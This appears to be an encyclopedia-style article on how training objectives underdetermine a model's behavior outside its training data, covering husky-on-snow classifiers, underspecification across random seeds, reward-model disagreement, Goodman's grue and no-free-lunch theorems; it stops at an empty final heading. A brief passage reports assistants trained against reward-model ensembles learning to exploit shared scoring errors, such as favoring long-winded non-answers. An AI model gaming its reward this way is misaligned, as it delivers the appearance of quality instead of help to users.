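# Specifying Intended Generalization in Training Objectives

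## Training objectives and inputs outside the training data

In machine learning, a training objective is the quantity that training reduces (a loss) or increases (a reward). The training procedure computes it on examples that the developers have collected or generated. Developers want the model to behave well on inputs outside this data too, such as a scan from a hospital that supplied no data, a street the test cars never drove down, or a request no tester thought of. The behavior they want on such inputs is called the intended generalization. AI safety researchers have not yet established how much of this behavior an objective can determine and how much depends on other features of the training process.

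### Models, losses and rewards

Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a model as a mathematical construct that takes in data and returns an output. A photo classifier, for example, takes in a grid of pixel values and returns a label such as "husky". The model's parameters are the numbers inside it that determine which output it returns for each input. A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, and most of its parameters are weights, which are the strengths of the connections. Training repeatedly changes the parameters in response to examples.

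A loss tells the training procedure which changes are improvements. It measures how far a prediction lies from the correct label, and the training loss is the average over the labeled examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)]

Here θ stands for all the parameters, f for the model, x₁ to xₙ for the training inputs and y₁ to yₙ for their labels. The simplest ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so that L is the share of training inputs the model gets wrong. Classifiers usually train on log loss instead, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5, 0.01 when it is 0.99, and 0 when it is 1. Log loss changes smoothly as the parameters change. Gradient descent, the usual training method, relies on this because it repeatedly calculates whether a small increase in each parameter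 would raise or lower the loss, then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it.

Some tasks don't come with correct labels. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs or takes actions and receives positive rewards for desirable ones and negative rewards for undesirable ones. Training then makes high-reward behavior more likely. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

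Large models are trained in several stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes pretraining as the stage in which a model sees billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio and acquires a broad base of information. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a narrower set of data to adapt it to a particular purpose, and this later stage usually includes reinforcement learning too. The objectives differ from stage to stage, but each one scores the model only on inputs that appear during training.

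### The same distribution and a different one

The training distribution is the source of the training inputs, and the training set is a finite sample from it. Developers normally shuffle their data and hold some back for testing, so that the training and test data come from the same distribution. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or IID. An IID test catches a model that has memorized its training examples, because memorized answers don't help on new ones.

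Testing a model on data from the same source as its training data doesn't show how it performs on data from elsewhere. Google's machine learning glossary calls independent and identically distributed (IID) data "the ideal gas of machine learning", a useful construct that almost never occurs exactly in the world. The glossary also defines machine learning in terms of useful predictions on new data from the same distribution as the training data, so its definition doesn't cover predictions on data from other distributions.

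Inputs from any other source are out-of-distribution (OOD). The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines test data as in-distribution if the joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(X, Y), is the same in training and testing, and as OOD if it differs. It distinguishes covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes but the correct label for any given input, P(Y | X), does not, from semantic shift, where the relation between inputs and labels changes.

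More things can change in reinforcement learning. An agent may start from an unfamiliar state, observe its surroundings through a different sensor, act in a world that responds differently, or collect rewards under different rules. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the label "OOD" does not specify which of these has changed.

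Pretraining on a large part of the internet has made the distinction between inputs inside and outside the training data less stark, but not obsolete. Broad pretraining often improves performance on new kinds of data, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, but the inputs a model receives in use still don't exactly follow the mixture it trained on.

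Choosing the classifier with the higher accuracy on held-out data can mean choosing the one that does worse on data from another source. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a paper on explaining classifiers' predictions, compared two classifiers trained to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The first was trained on the full posts, including headers and authors' names. The second was trained after researchers removed by hand many of the features that would not carry over to other texts. On held-out posts from the same collection, the first was more accurate, at 94.0% against 88.6%. On websites about the two subjects, with 819 pages for each, the first fell to 57.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while the second reached 69.0%.

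Models that make mistakes outside their training distribution may still be generalizing, but in ways people did not intend. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that confidently label an abstract pattern of curves and lines "guitar". The classifiers have applied something they learned from guitar photos to a picture unlike any they trained on. The paper calls this "a failure to generalise in the intended direction". Such failures can happen because the training data may not record what people intended.

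### Huskies on snow, huskies on grass

Beth Barnes gives an example in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. Developers want to classify photos of dogs by breed, and they have a labeled set of photos and an unlabeled set. Every husky in the labeled photos happens to be standing on snow, but some of the huskies in the unlabeled photos are standing on grass.

Two candidate rules for the label "husky" fit the training data equally well but differ on other inputs. The dog rule applies the label to a large, fluffy dog that looks rather like a wolf. The white-pixel rule applies it to any photo with a lot of white in the lower half.

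Barnes attaches no numbers to the example, but it is easy to put some in. Suppose there are 1,000 labeled photos, of which 200 show huskies. Suppose also that no other dog in them stands on snow and that no other breed looks like a wolf. (Without those two assumptions one rule or the other would already make mistakes in training.) Both rules then label every training photo correctly. A model that followed either of them with full confidence would have a training loss of exactly zero. If the source of the photos always pairs huskies with snow and other dogs with grass, an IID test cannot separate the rules either. The new photos can:

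| Photos (1,000 in each set, 200 of them huskies) | Errors of the dog rule | Errors of the white-pixel rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training photos: all huskies on snow, all other dogs on grass | 0 | 0 |
| IID test photos from the same source | 0 | 0 |
| New photos: half the huskies on grass, all other dogs on grass | 0 | 100 (10%) |
| New photos: half the huskies on grass, half the other dogs on snow | 0 | 500 (50%) |

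In general, if h is the share of huskies among the photos, g the share of huskies on grass and s the share of other dogs on snow, the white-pixel rule has an error rate of h × g + (1 − h) × s. With half the huskies on grass and nothing else changed, the error rate is 0.2 × 0.5, or only 10%, even though the rule misses half of all huskies. In the last row, snow carries no information about breed, so the rule does no better than chance.

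The shift in the example is a mild covariate shift. The mix of photos has changed, but the correct answers are the same, since a husky on grass is still a husky.

### Do real models learn the wrong rule?

*Why Should I Trust You?* describes a simple classifier trained to distinguish wolves from huskies using features from an existing image network. The 20 training photos were picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photos, the classifier labeled a photo "wolf" whenever it had snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's color, position or pose.

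The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies, so the result doesn't show how often classifiers learn such rules by accident. They wanted to test whether people would notice the problem. They showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and only 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw which parts of each photo had driven the prediction, 25 mentioned snow or the background, and three still trusted the classifier. The sample is small, but the students had relevant training and only ten photos to examine.

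Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People use shape, but the network learned to use location. It did very well on an IID test but dropped to random guessing when the shapes appeared in other places. The researchers designed the pictures to produce this result but did not tamper with the network.

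The same paper also describes an accidental case, in which a classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had become very good at recognizing the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others.

The evidence is harder to interpret for large modern models. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer how models represent images, uses CounterAnimal, a collection of photos of 45 kinds of animal, some in their typical surroundings and some in unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. The collection's creators tested CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with text, and found decent accuracy on the typical photos and a significant drop on the unusual ones. They took this as a sign that CLIP relies partly on the background. *Concept Regions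 Matter* (2025) disputes this, because its analysis of one CLIP model on the same photos traced most of the failures to fine-grained confusions between classes rather than to the background. A drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds is therefore a good reason to suspect that a model has learned something like a white-pixel rule, but it doesn't prove it.

### What could favor the dog rule

When several solutions fit the training data equally well, other factors determine which one a network finds. These factors are usually called inductive bias, which *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) defines as the factors other than the data that influence which solution a network finds. An inductive bias can favor some solutions without ruling out others. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) uses the term "soft inductive bias" for a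 preference among solutions, even ones that fit the data equally well, in a model flexible enough to represent them all. Geirhos and colleagues use a broader definition that includes the training data and the loss. The narrower definition is more useful here because it allows one to ask which of these factors led the network to one solution over another.

A prior expresses such a preference by assigning each possible rule a plausibility before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior odds between two rules by the ratio of the probabilities they give the data. The dog rule and the white-pixel rule predict the training labels equally well, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Whether a learner starts with odds of 1000 to 1 in favor of the dog rule or with even odds, it will have the same odds after seeing the photos, and more photos of huskies on snow would not change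 them.

Barnes's diagnosis is that a human prior favors the dog rule over the white-pixel rule, but a neural network's prior probably does not. Barnes proposes a way to use the human prior. Underspecification is the broader condition in which a training pipeline can return many models that have equally good held-out scores but behave differently elsewhere.

Training might produce the dog rule instead of the white-pixel rule in several ways. Developers could add a term to the loss or reward that penalizes something besides wrong labels. The learner's own bias might be enough if the architecture and training method happen to lead to the dog rule first. People could choose between the two rules, since most would recognize at once which one is about huskies. Developers could also add photographs of huskies on grass to the training data.

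## Why models with equal scores behave differently elsewhere

Barnes designed the husky example so that two rules would fit the photos equally well. Researchers can check whether ordinary training data also allow such ties by training the same model several times and comparing the results. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) did this for image recognition, medical imaging, language and hospital records in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, and found ties in all four areas.

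### The set of models a pipeline could return

D'Amour and colleagues look at a whole training pipeline: the type of model, the data, the loss, the training method and the final test on held-out data. Let F be all the models of the given type and P the training distribution. The predictive risk of a model f is its expected loss on new examples from P:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P

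F* is the set of models in F whose risk is about as low as the pipeline can reach. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*. This is harmless if the members all behave alike, but it matters when they give different answers on inputs from outside P. A pipeline that selects models by held-out score alone returns an arbitrary member of F*, so it may not return a good model even though F* may well contain one.

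A standard epidemic model with two parameters gives a simple example. β is the rate at which infected people pass the disease on, and D is the number of days they stay infectious. In the first weeks, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine this difference but not β or D individually. The growth rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both pairs fit the early counts equally well. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 4.5% with the second.

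D'Amour and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind and got predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the starting value of D in gradient descent. They generated the case counts from the epidemic model itself, so the model had the right form and only later data was missing.

### Ink marks beside skin lesions

Other failures occur because the model with the lowest risk in training relies on information that is missing where the model is used. D'Amour and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Winkler and others of a network that diagnosed skin lesions from photos. The network relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. A doctor may know things that the photo doesn't show, so the ink can carry information about the diagnosis that the rest of the picture lacks. The model with the lowest risk on such photos has to use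 the ink, but it can't do so in a clinic that uses the model before a doctor has marked the lesion.

This failure is structural because the model that scores best on the training distribution is the wrong one. A model that ignored the ink would score worse on held-out photos, so it isn't in F*. More photos from the same source wouldn't help. The pneumonia classifier that recognized hospitals is probably a structural failure too, since a hospital's pneumonia rate helps classify scans that are hard to read.

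In an underspecified pipeline, F* contains the intended model and others that developers don't want. D'Amour and colleagues draw two practical consequences. If a failure is structural, identically trained models should all show the same defect, whereas underspecification lets the defect vary from one run to the next. Repairs also affect held-out scores differently. Steering a model away from the ink lowers its score, but choosing a better member of F* should not. They found an example in models that predict kidney injury from hospital records. The models used the time of day at which staff recorded data, which can reflect ward routines as well as a patient's health. A model trained without the time stamps did equally well on held-out records.

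Real datasets can have both problems at once. Much of the research on structural failure, including work on the invariance penalties discussed later, uses data from several sources to distinguish stable patterns from local ones.

### Retraining with a different seed

Nobody can list all the members of F* for a large neural network, but developers can collect a few by training with different random seeds. A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and it usually determines the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. Developers have no reason to prefer one seed over another.

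D'Amour and colleagues first train the same model several times on the same data, changing only the seed or another minor detail. They check that the resulting models have nearly equal scores on held-out data, so all of them belong to F*. Then they run every model on stress tests, which are evaluations designed to probe behavior that a held-out score doesn't measure, and look for a spread between models. If one model loses 10 points on blurred photos and another loses 30, the training data didn't fully determine how the models handle blur. A loss of 20 points by every model could instead mean that the photos are just harder or that the failure is structural.

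They use three types of stress test:

- A stratified test divides an ordinary test set into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and compares accuracy between them.
- A shifted test draws its inputs from a different distribution, for instance photos from a new camera or photos with added blur.
- A contrastive test changes one detail of a single input, such as "a man" to "a woman" in a sentence, and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't. It can reveal problems that disappear in an average.

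A spread in stress-test scores could have more ordinary explanations, so D'Amour and colleagues also check three things. They compare the spread with the spread in held-out scores, or with the differences between quite dissimilar systems. They check whether the held-out score predicts the stress-test score, because if it does, the models weren't really tied. And they check that the differences are systematic, since small test sets produce some spread by chance.

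### Photos, patients and pronouns

The image recognition experiments used ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos. They compared 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, trained from scratch, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger collection and then fine-tuned. One stress test used distorted versions of the ImageNet test photos. Another, ObjectNet, used photos of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

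| Test photos | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast altered | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness altered | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated photos as on ordinary ones, and the held-out score did little to predict which copies would do well. Changes in brightness produced much less variation. Average scores on ObjectNet also looked stable, but the copies often disagreed about individual photos. Two copies gave different labels to 51% of the ObjectNet photos, against about 25% of ordinary photos of the same kinds of object. Some of this disagreement reflects lower accuracy, because two copies that both mislabel a photo can choose different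 wrong labels. Still, certain copies did better or worse on ObjectNet than chance would explain.

The medical results are weaker. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photos of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of new photos (287, against 3,712) doesn't fully explain the difference. They also trained ten copies of a model that identifies skin conditions and compared their accuracy across skin types. Of the four groups they checked for sampling noise, only one showed more variation than expected by chance (p = 0.03). That is weak evidence when four groups were tested, and they call the result exploratory.

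The language study used BERT, a Google language model with 340 million parameters. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times, which gave 100 models per task. On one task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. For the stress test, they used sentences in which the wording settles the answer but a model could instead guess from the profession, for example by assuming that a nurse is a woman. The correlation between each model's bias and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. An earlier comparison of different types of pronoun system had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55, so changing the random seed made about as much difference as changing the type of system.

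In a second task, rating how similar two sentences are, the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Held-out scores predicted very little of the variation in either task, so a model can be accurate without a strong gender bias. Models that shared a pretraining seed also tended to resemble each other, especially on pronouns; fine-tuning hadn't erased the differences between the pretrained versions.

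The seed is only one of many arbitrary choices in a pipeline, so these spreads probably understate the problem. Another is which genetic variants to use in a risk score, since many occur together so regularly that one can stand in for another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that used different stand-ins, and all did about equally well on British patients. The predictors' performance varied far more widely on other patients, and the rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

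### Repeating the test on pretrained models

As of late 2026, these experiments are old, and they used small models. One might have expected pretraining on far more data to settle many of the ties. Repeating the test properly requires pretraining a model many times, which is very expensive, so recent evidence comes from small language models or from repeated fine-tuning of larger ones.

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten pretraining runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks barely depended on the seed, apart from two runs at the largest size whose training loss had spiked. Individual answers varied more, and agreement between models with different seeds on multiple-choice questions settled at about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

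Larger models seem to agree more. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities from five of the ten runs at each size on ordinary held-out text, where one would expect the most agreement. Early in training the models became more alike, as they all learned how common each word is. They then moved sharply apart when they began to use context, even though every model's loss kept falling. After that the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare words, models with different seeds disagreed more at the end of training than before it began.

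The closest recent match to the 2020 protocol is a speech recognition study. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained speech model with 2 billion parameters on 460 hours of audiobook recordings, using six seeds. Every run began from identical weights, so the seed could affect little besides the order of the examples and which units were randomly switched off during training. On held-out audiobooks, the share of words the models got wrong differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, the share differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run with the best audiobook score had the worst Common Voice score.

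Ginjala and colleagues also tried an 8-billion-parameter version with three seeds and found differences of 0.06 and 2.66 points. These figures don't establish that size helps, because three runs will usually cover a narrower range than six. More data gave a clearer result. The researchers compared how much the seed and a deliberate design choice, how strongly the model compresses audio, affected 30 measures of fairness between groups of speakers. With 460 hours of training data, the seed caused more variation than compression on 23 of the 30 measures, but with 960 hours of more varied recordings, it did so on only six.

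Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, used a tiny model so that they could train it many times. They pretrained a six-layer network 278 times on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned every network to calculate angles between lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning question used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the stress test mixed the two groups. The networks' pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Choosing the networks with the lowest pretraining loss hardly helped, since only two of the 27 lowest were among the 15 that generalized best.

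Yang and Park also showed what differed between the runs. When they fed each city's true coordinates into the network throughout training, accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Shuffled coordinates produced no gain. So the networks that failed had learned a poor internal map of the world during pretraining, though it was good enough for the pretraining statements and for questions within each group.

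They found differences in real language models too. They took Pythia models from ten training runs at each size, fine-tuned them on facts about invented people and places, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 at 160 million parameters and from 0.30 to 0.54 at 410 million. The larger models did better but varied more, though the two runs with loss spikes may account for some of the extra variation.

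Seeds also affect reward models, which are networks trained on human comparisons to score another model's answers. Those scores then serve as the training objective. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, combined five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds to train 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but when two with different pretraining seeds picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time, on both reported tasks and at every size. Agreement fell further after a language model was trained on one reward model's scores, because the training moved its answers away from those the human raters had compared. A developer who trains one reward model therefore gets one of several possible objectives, depending on the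 seed.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) repeated part of this with ten reward models built on the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their scores for the same answers differed by more than a harmless constant offset.

Safety behavior can also vary, though perhaps less dramatically. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned several models five times each on the same data. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model ended with a harmfulness score of either 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed.

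Models with nearly equal held-out scores can still differ greatly on inputs unlike the training data, although variation between seeds has shrunk in some respects. Average benchmark scores are stable, larger models agree more on ordinary text, and more varied training data reduces the differences between seeds. None of these studies repeats pretraining at close to the size of current commercial models.

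### When every seed agrees

If the variation disappeared in larger models, they would be more predictable, but they might still not have learned what their designers intended. Different seeds only sample the models that one training method tends to find, which may be a small part of F*. If a network always learned about white pixels before it learned anything about dogs, every seed would produce a white-pixel classifier.

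Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, proposed a measure that doesn't rely on the seed to turn up alternatives. They define the degree of underspecification as a ratio of volumes:

degree = vol(H′) / vol(H)

Here H is the set of all models with a given architecture. H′ is the largest subset whose members all have low training and validation losses but make different predictions on OOD inputs. A large ratio means many different models fit the data.

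Taken literally, the definition is flawed because it allows at most two models in H′. It requires every pair of models to disagree on nearly all OOD inputs, but with yes-or-no labels, at least two of any three models must agree on each input. In practice, Teney and colleagues use a weaker requirement. They train several models together and count how many can fit the data while relying on different features.

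They enforce this with two penalties. For each model and training image, they calculate the input gradient, which describes how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. The first penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between two models' gradients. It is zero when the gradients are perpendicular, which means the models respond to unrelated changes in the image. This penalty alone is too easy to satisfy, because each model can rely on a few isolated pixels of its own. The second penalty therefore keeps the gradients close to the ways real images vary, which the researchers estimate from unlabeled images.

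They tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four matched the label, so a model could use any of them. In each of four test sets, only one picture matched the label and the others were random. Ordinary training produced a model with 99.8% accuracy when the handwritten digit matched the label and about 50%, no better than guessing, in the other three cases. Every copy they trained this way relied on the digit, the easiest of the four to learn. With the penalties, and after some further fine-tuning and combining of models, the best model for each picture averaged 85.4% across the test sets. Models trained directly on data like the test data averaged 85.5%, so the original training data did contain the information needed to learn from the other three pictures.

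The collages are artificial, but a medical dataset called Camelyon17 gave a similar result. The task is to recognize tumors in images of tissue, and the test images come from hospitals that supplied no training data. Teney and colleagues took a trained network, froze everything except its final classifier, and retrained that part with six seeds. Accuracy at the test hospitals was 68.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so changing the seed gave no sign that the task had other solutions. When they trained twelve classifiers at once with the penalties, accuracy spread widely above and below that figure, and the best classifier in each run averaged 81.6%. The frozen network already contained the useful features, but ordinary training didn't make use of them with any of the six seeds.

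Models trained from different seeds can also make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five reward models into an ensemble, hoping that the others would offset any one model's errors. This helped, especially when the models had different pretraining seeds, but all five shared some errors. In one example, every model gave a high score to a long-winded reply that didn't answer the question. Training against the ensemble still taught assistants to overuse formulaic answers. In Yang and Park's experiment, 216 of the 278 networks fell in the range counted as a failure to generalize. Someone who trained only three would have had a 47% chance of seeing all three fail, and might have concluded that this type of network couldn't do the task.

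A single trained model can also settle on one reading of an ambiguous request and repeat it, which gives the user no hint that other readings exist. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave coding models task descriptions with details missing and collected ten programs per task from each model. For 50% to 73% of the tasks in one benchmark, depending on the model, all ten programs behaved identically.

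After finding the alternatives, a developer still has to choose between them. For the tissue images, Teney and colleagues picked the best classifiers by their accuracy at the new hospitals, which a developer normally wouldn't know. But they found that accuracy on 1% of the labeled test images, fewer than 1,000, predicted accuracy on the full test set almost perfectly. Held-out images from the training hospitals could not replace this sample, however many there were.

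## What a loss says about inputs it is never computed on

Repeated training runs produce models that score equally well but behave differently on other inputs. Such ties are hard to avoid because a loss averaged over training inputs contains no term for any other input, so it can't rank two models that differ only on inputs outside the training set.

### The equal-loss argument

The argument has three steps:

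1. The training loss depends on a model only through its outputs on the training inputs.
2. Two models with the same outputs on those inputs therefore have the same training loss.
3. A flexible class of models contains some that agree on every training input and differ on others.

Something other than the loss must then determine which of these models training returns.

For the proof, suppose two models f and g satisfy f(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ) for every training input. Then ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) = ℓ(g(xᵢ), yᵢ) for each i, so L(f) = L(g). This holds for any ℓ, and also if L is the worst case or a weighted sum instead of the average. More data from the same source doesn't help if f and g differ only on inputs that have probability zero under the training distribution, because their expected losses are then equal too.

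The first step is true of a plain average loss, but it fails once developers add a term that depends on something else, such as the size of the weights. Two models with the same average loss can then have different total losses.

The third step depends on the class of models. Suppose the training data consist of two points, with label 2 at x = 1 and label 4 at x = 2. Only one straight line fits them, y = 2x, and it gives 6 at x = 3. If quadratic curves are also allowed, y = 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2) fits both points for every value of c, because the extra term is zero at both. At x = 3 it gives 6 + 2c, which can be any number. A developer can remove the tie by allowing only straight lines, but then the developer has chosen the answer at x = 3, because two points aren't enough to establish that the relation is straight.

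A learner might still return the dog rule every time, so the argument doesn't show that training will return the wrong model or a random one. The argument also covers only exact ties. In practice, one rule may fit slightly better than another and be selected for that reason.

### Grue emeralds and tasty oatmeal

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the same difficulty in 1954. Call an object "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

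Goodman argued that "grue" is not a contrived word merely because its definition mentions a date. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green". A preference for simple rules therefore doesn't determine which rule to choose until one has chosen the language in which to measure simplicity.

Goodman's puzzle requires only that the evidence include no object on which the hypotheses differ. It shows that people's reason for expecting green emeralds must include more than the list of observations, but not that they are wrong to expect them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, take it as a puzzle about what induction is. There is always more than one pattern in the past, so a guarantee that past patterns will continue wouldn't determine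 which pattern to extend.

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learning program cannot classify anything new if it treats every rule consistent with its examples as equally good. In an example from Sterkenburg and Grünwald, a bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which gives eight kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for which kinds are tasty. Suppose the program is given the answers for six kinds. Four rules remain, one for each way of labeling the last two kinds. For either of those kinds, two of the remaining rules give "tasty" and two give "not tasty", so a vote among them is a tie. To do better, the program needs some basis other than the data for preferring one rule. Mitchell called such a basis a bias, and his argument does not establish which biases are good.

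### What the no-free-lunch theorems add

The oatmeal example also illustrates the no-free-lunch theorems, a group of results David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. Any guess about the two unseen kinds of bowl is right about both under one of the four remaining rules, right about only one under two of them, and wrong about both under the last. Its average error across the four rules is therefore 1/2. A careful learner has the same average error as one that always guesses the opposite.

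The result holds when the average gives every possible labeling the same weight, only errors on inputs outside the training set count, and the loss is suitably symmetric, as the number of wrong answers is.

Most of the criticism has been directed at the equal weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that it effectively assumes learning is impossible, since under it the next label is a coin flip however many examples the learner has seen. It is therefore unsurprising that all learners do equally badly under this assumption. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, answers that the equal weighting is a mathematical tool that nobody has to believe in. Pointing out that the real world is more orderly doesn't establish which algorithm suits it.

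Wolpert's favorite example is anti-cross-validation, which compares several algorithms on held-out data and chooses the worst, where cross-validation would choose the best. Across all possible target functions, weighted by performance, anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation as often as it loses. Wolpert can't imagine a scientist who would prefer it, but notes that it is hard to state the assumption about the world that makes cross-validation the better choice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, and that whoever wants to average over possible worlds should justify the weights.

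They also give a weaker statement that needs no average. Any algorithm that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. The husky photos are an example. A developer who wanted to detect snow would have given every photo the same label as the developer who wanted to detect huskies. A learner that returns the dog rule from these photos works for one developer and fails the other, and no algorithm that is given only the photos and labels can work for both.

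Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't find this alarming. Many standard algorithms take as input both the data and a class of models that the user chooses. Such an algorithm can be justified relative to that choice, though the user still has to choose the class well.

The equal-loss argument doesn't depend on the no-free-lunch theorems, which are sometimes cited as the reason a loss can't determine behavior on new kinds of input. The theorems compare learners across many possible truths, and they apply even when the new inputs come from the training distribution. The equal-loss argument keeps the truth fixed and compares two models under one loss, so objections to the theorems' equal weighting of possible truths don't apply to it.

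### Guarantees when the distribution changes

Research on domain adaptation directly studies changes of distribution. A learner gets labeled inputs from a source, such as one hospital, and must do well on a target, such as another hospital, from which it gets at most unlabeled inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* includes an impossibility result that closely resembles the equal-loss argument. Suppose a region A of inputs occurs in the target but never in the source, and nothing restricts the labels there. Two target problems can then match on everything the learner observes but have opposite labels on A. Any rule the learner returns is wrong about each input in A in one of the two problems. If A makes up 10% of the target, as huskies on grass did in one set of new photos, the rule's error rate is at least 5% on at least one of the problems.

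A guarantee requires some assumption that connects the source to the target. The standard bound is:

target error ≤ source error + discrepancy + λ

The discrepancy is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the class achieves.

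In the husky example, suppose the class contains only the dog rule and the white-pixel rule, and training has returned the white-pixel rule. Its source error is 0, and λ is also 0 because the dog rule is right everywhere. The two rules agree on every training photo but disagree on 10% of the new ones, so the discrepancy is 0.1. The bound is therefore 0.1, which equals the white-pixel rule's error rate on the new photos. With a more flexible class, the bound soon becomes useless. If source and target inputs are easy to tell apart, such a class will contain two rules that agree on almost every source input and disagree on almost every target input, which pushes the discrepancy toward 1.

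A general guarantee needs both a small discrepancy and a small λ, as Shai Ben-David and colleagues showed in 2010 and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) summarizes. Covariate shift, where each input keeps its correct label, does not make up for the lack of either one. In each case there are problems on which a learner's error exceeds 1/2 with a probability above 1/2.

The husky example shows that assuming covariate shift helps little, since the training labels give the learner no reason to choose the rule based on the dog. But the theorems are worst-case results. They rule out a guarantee that covers every target problem, and a model may still do well at the next hospital. In one recent line of work, the learner examines unlabeled target inputs and either returns a predictor with low error or rejects the whole sample.

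### Reward functions that cover every state

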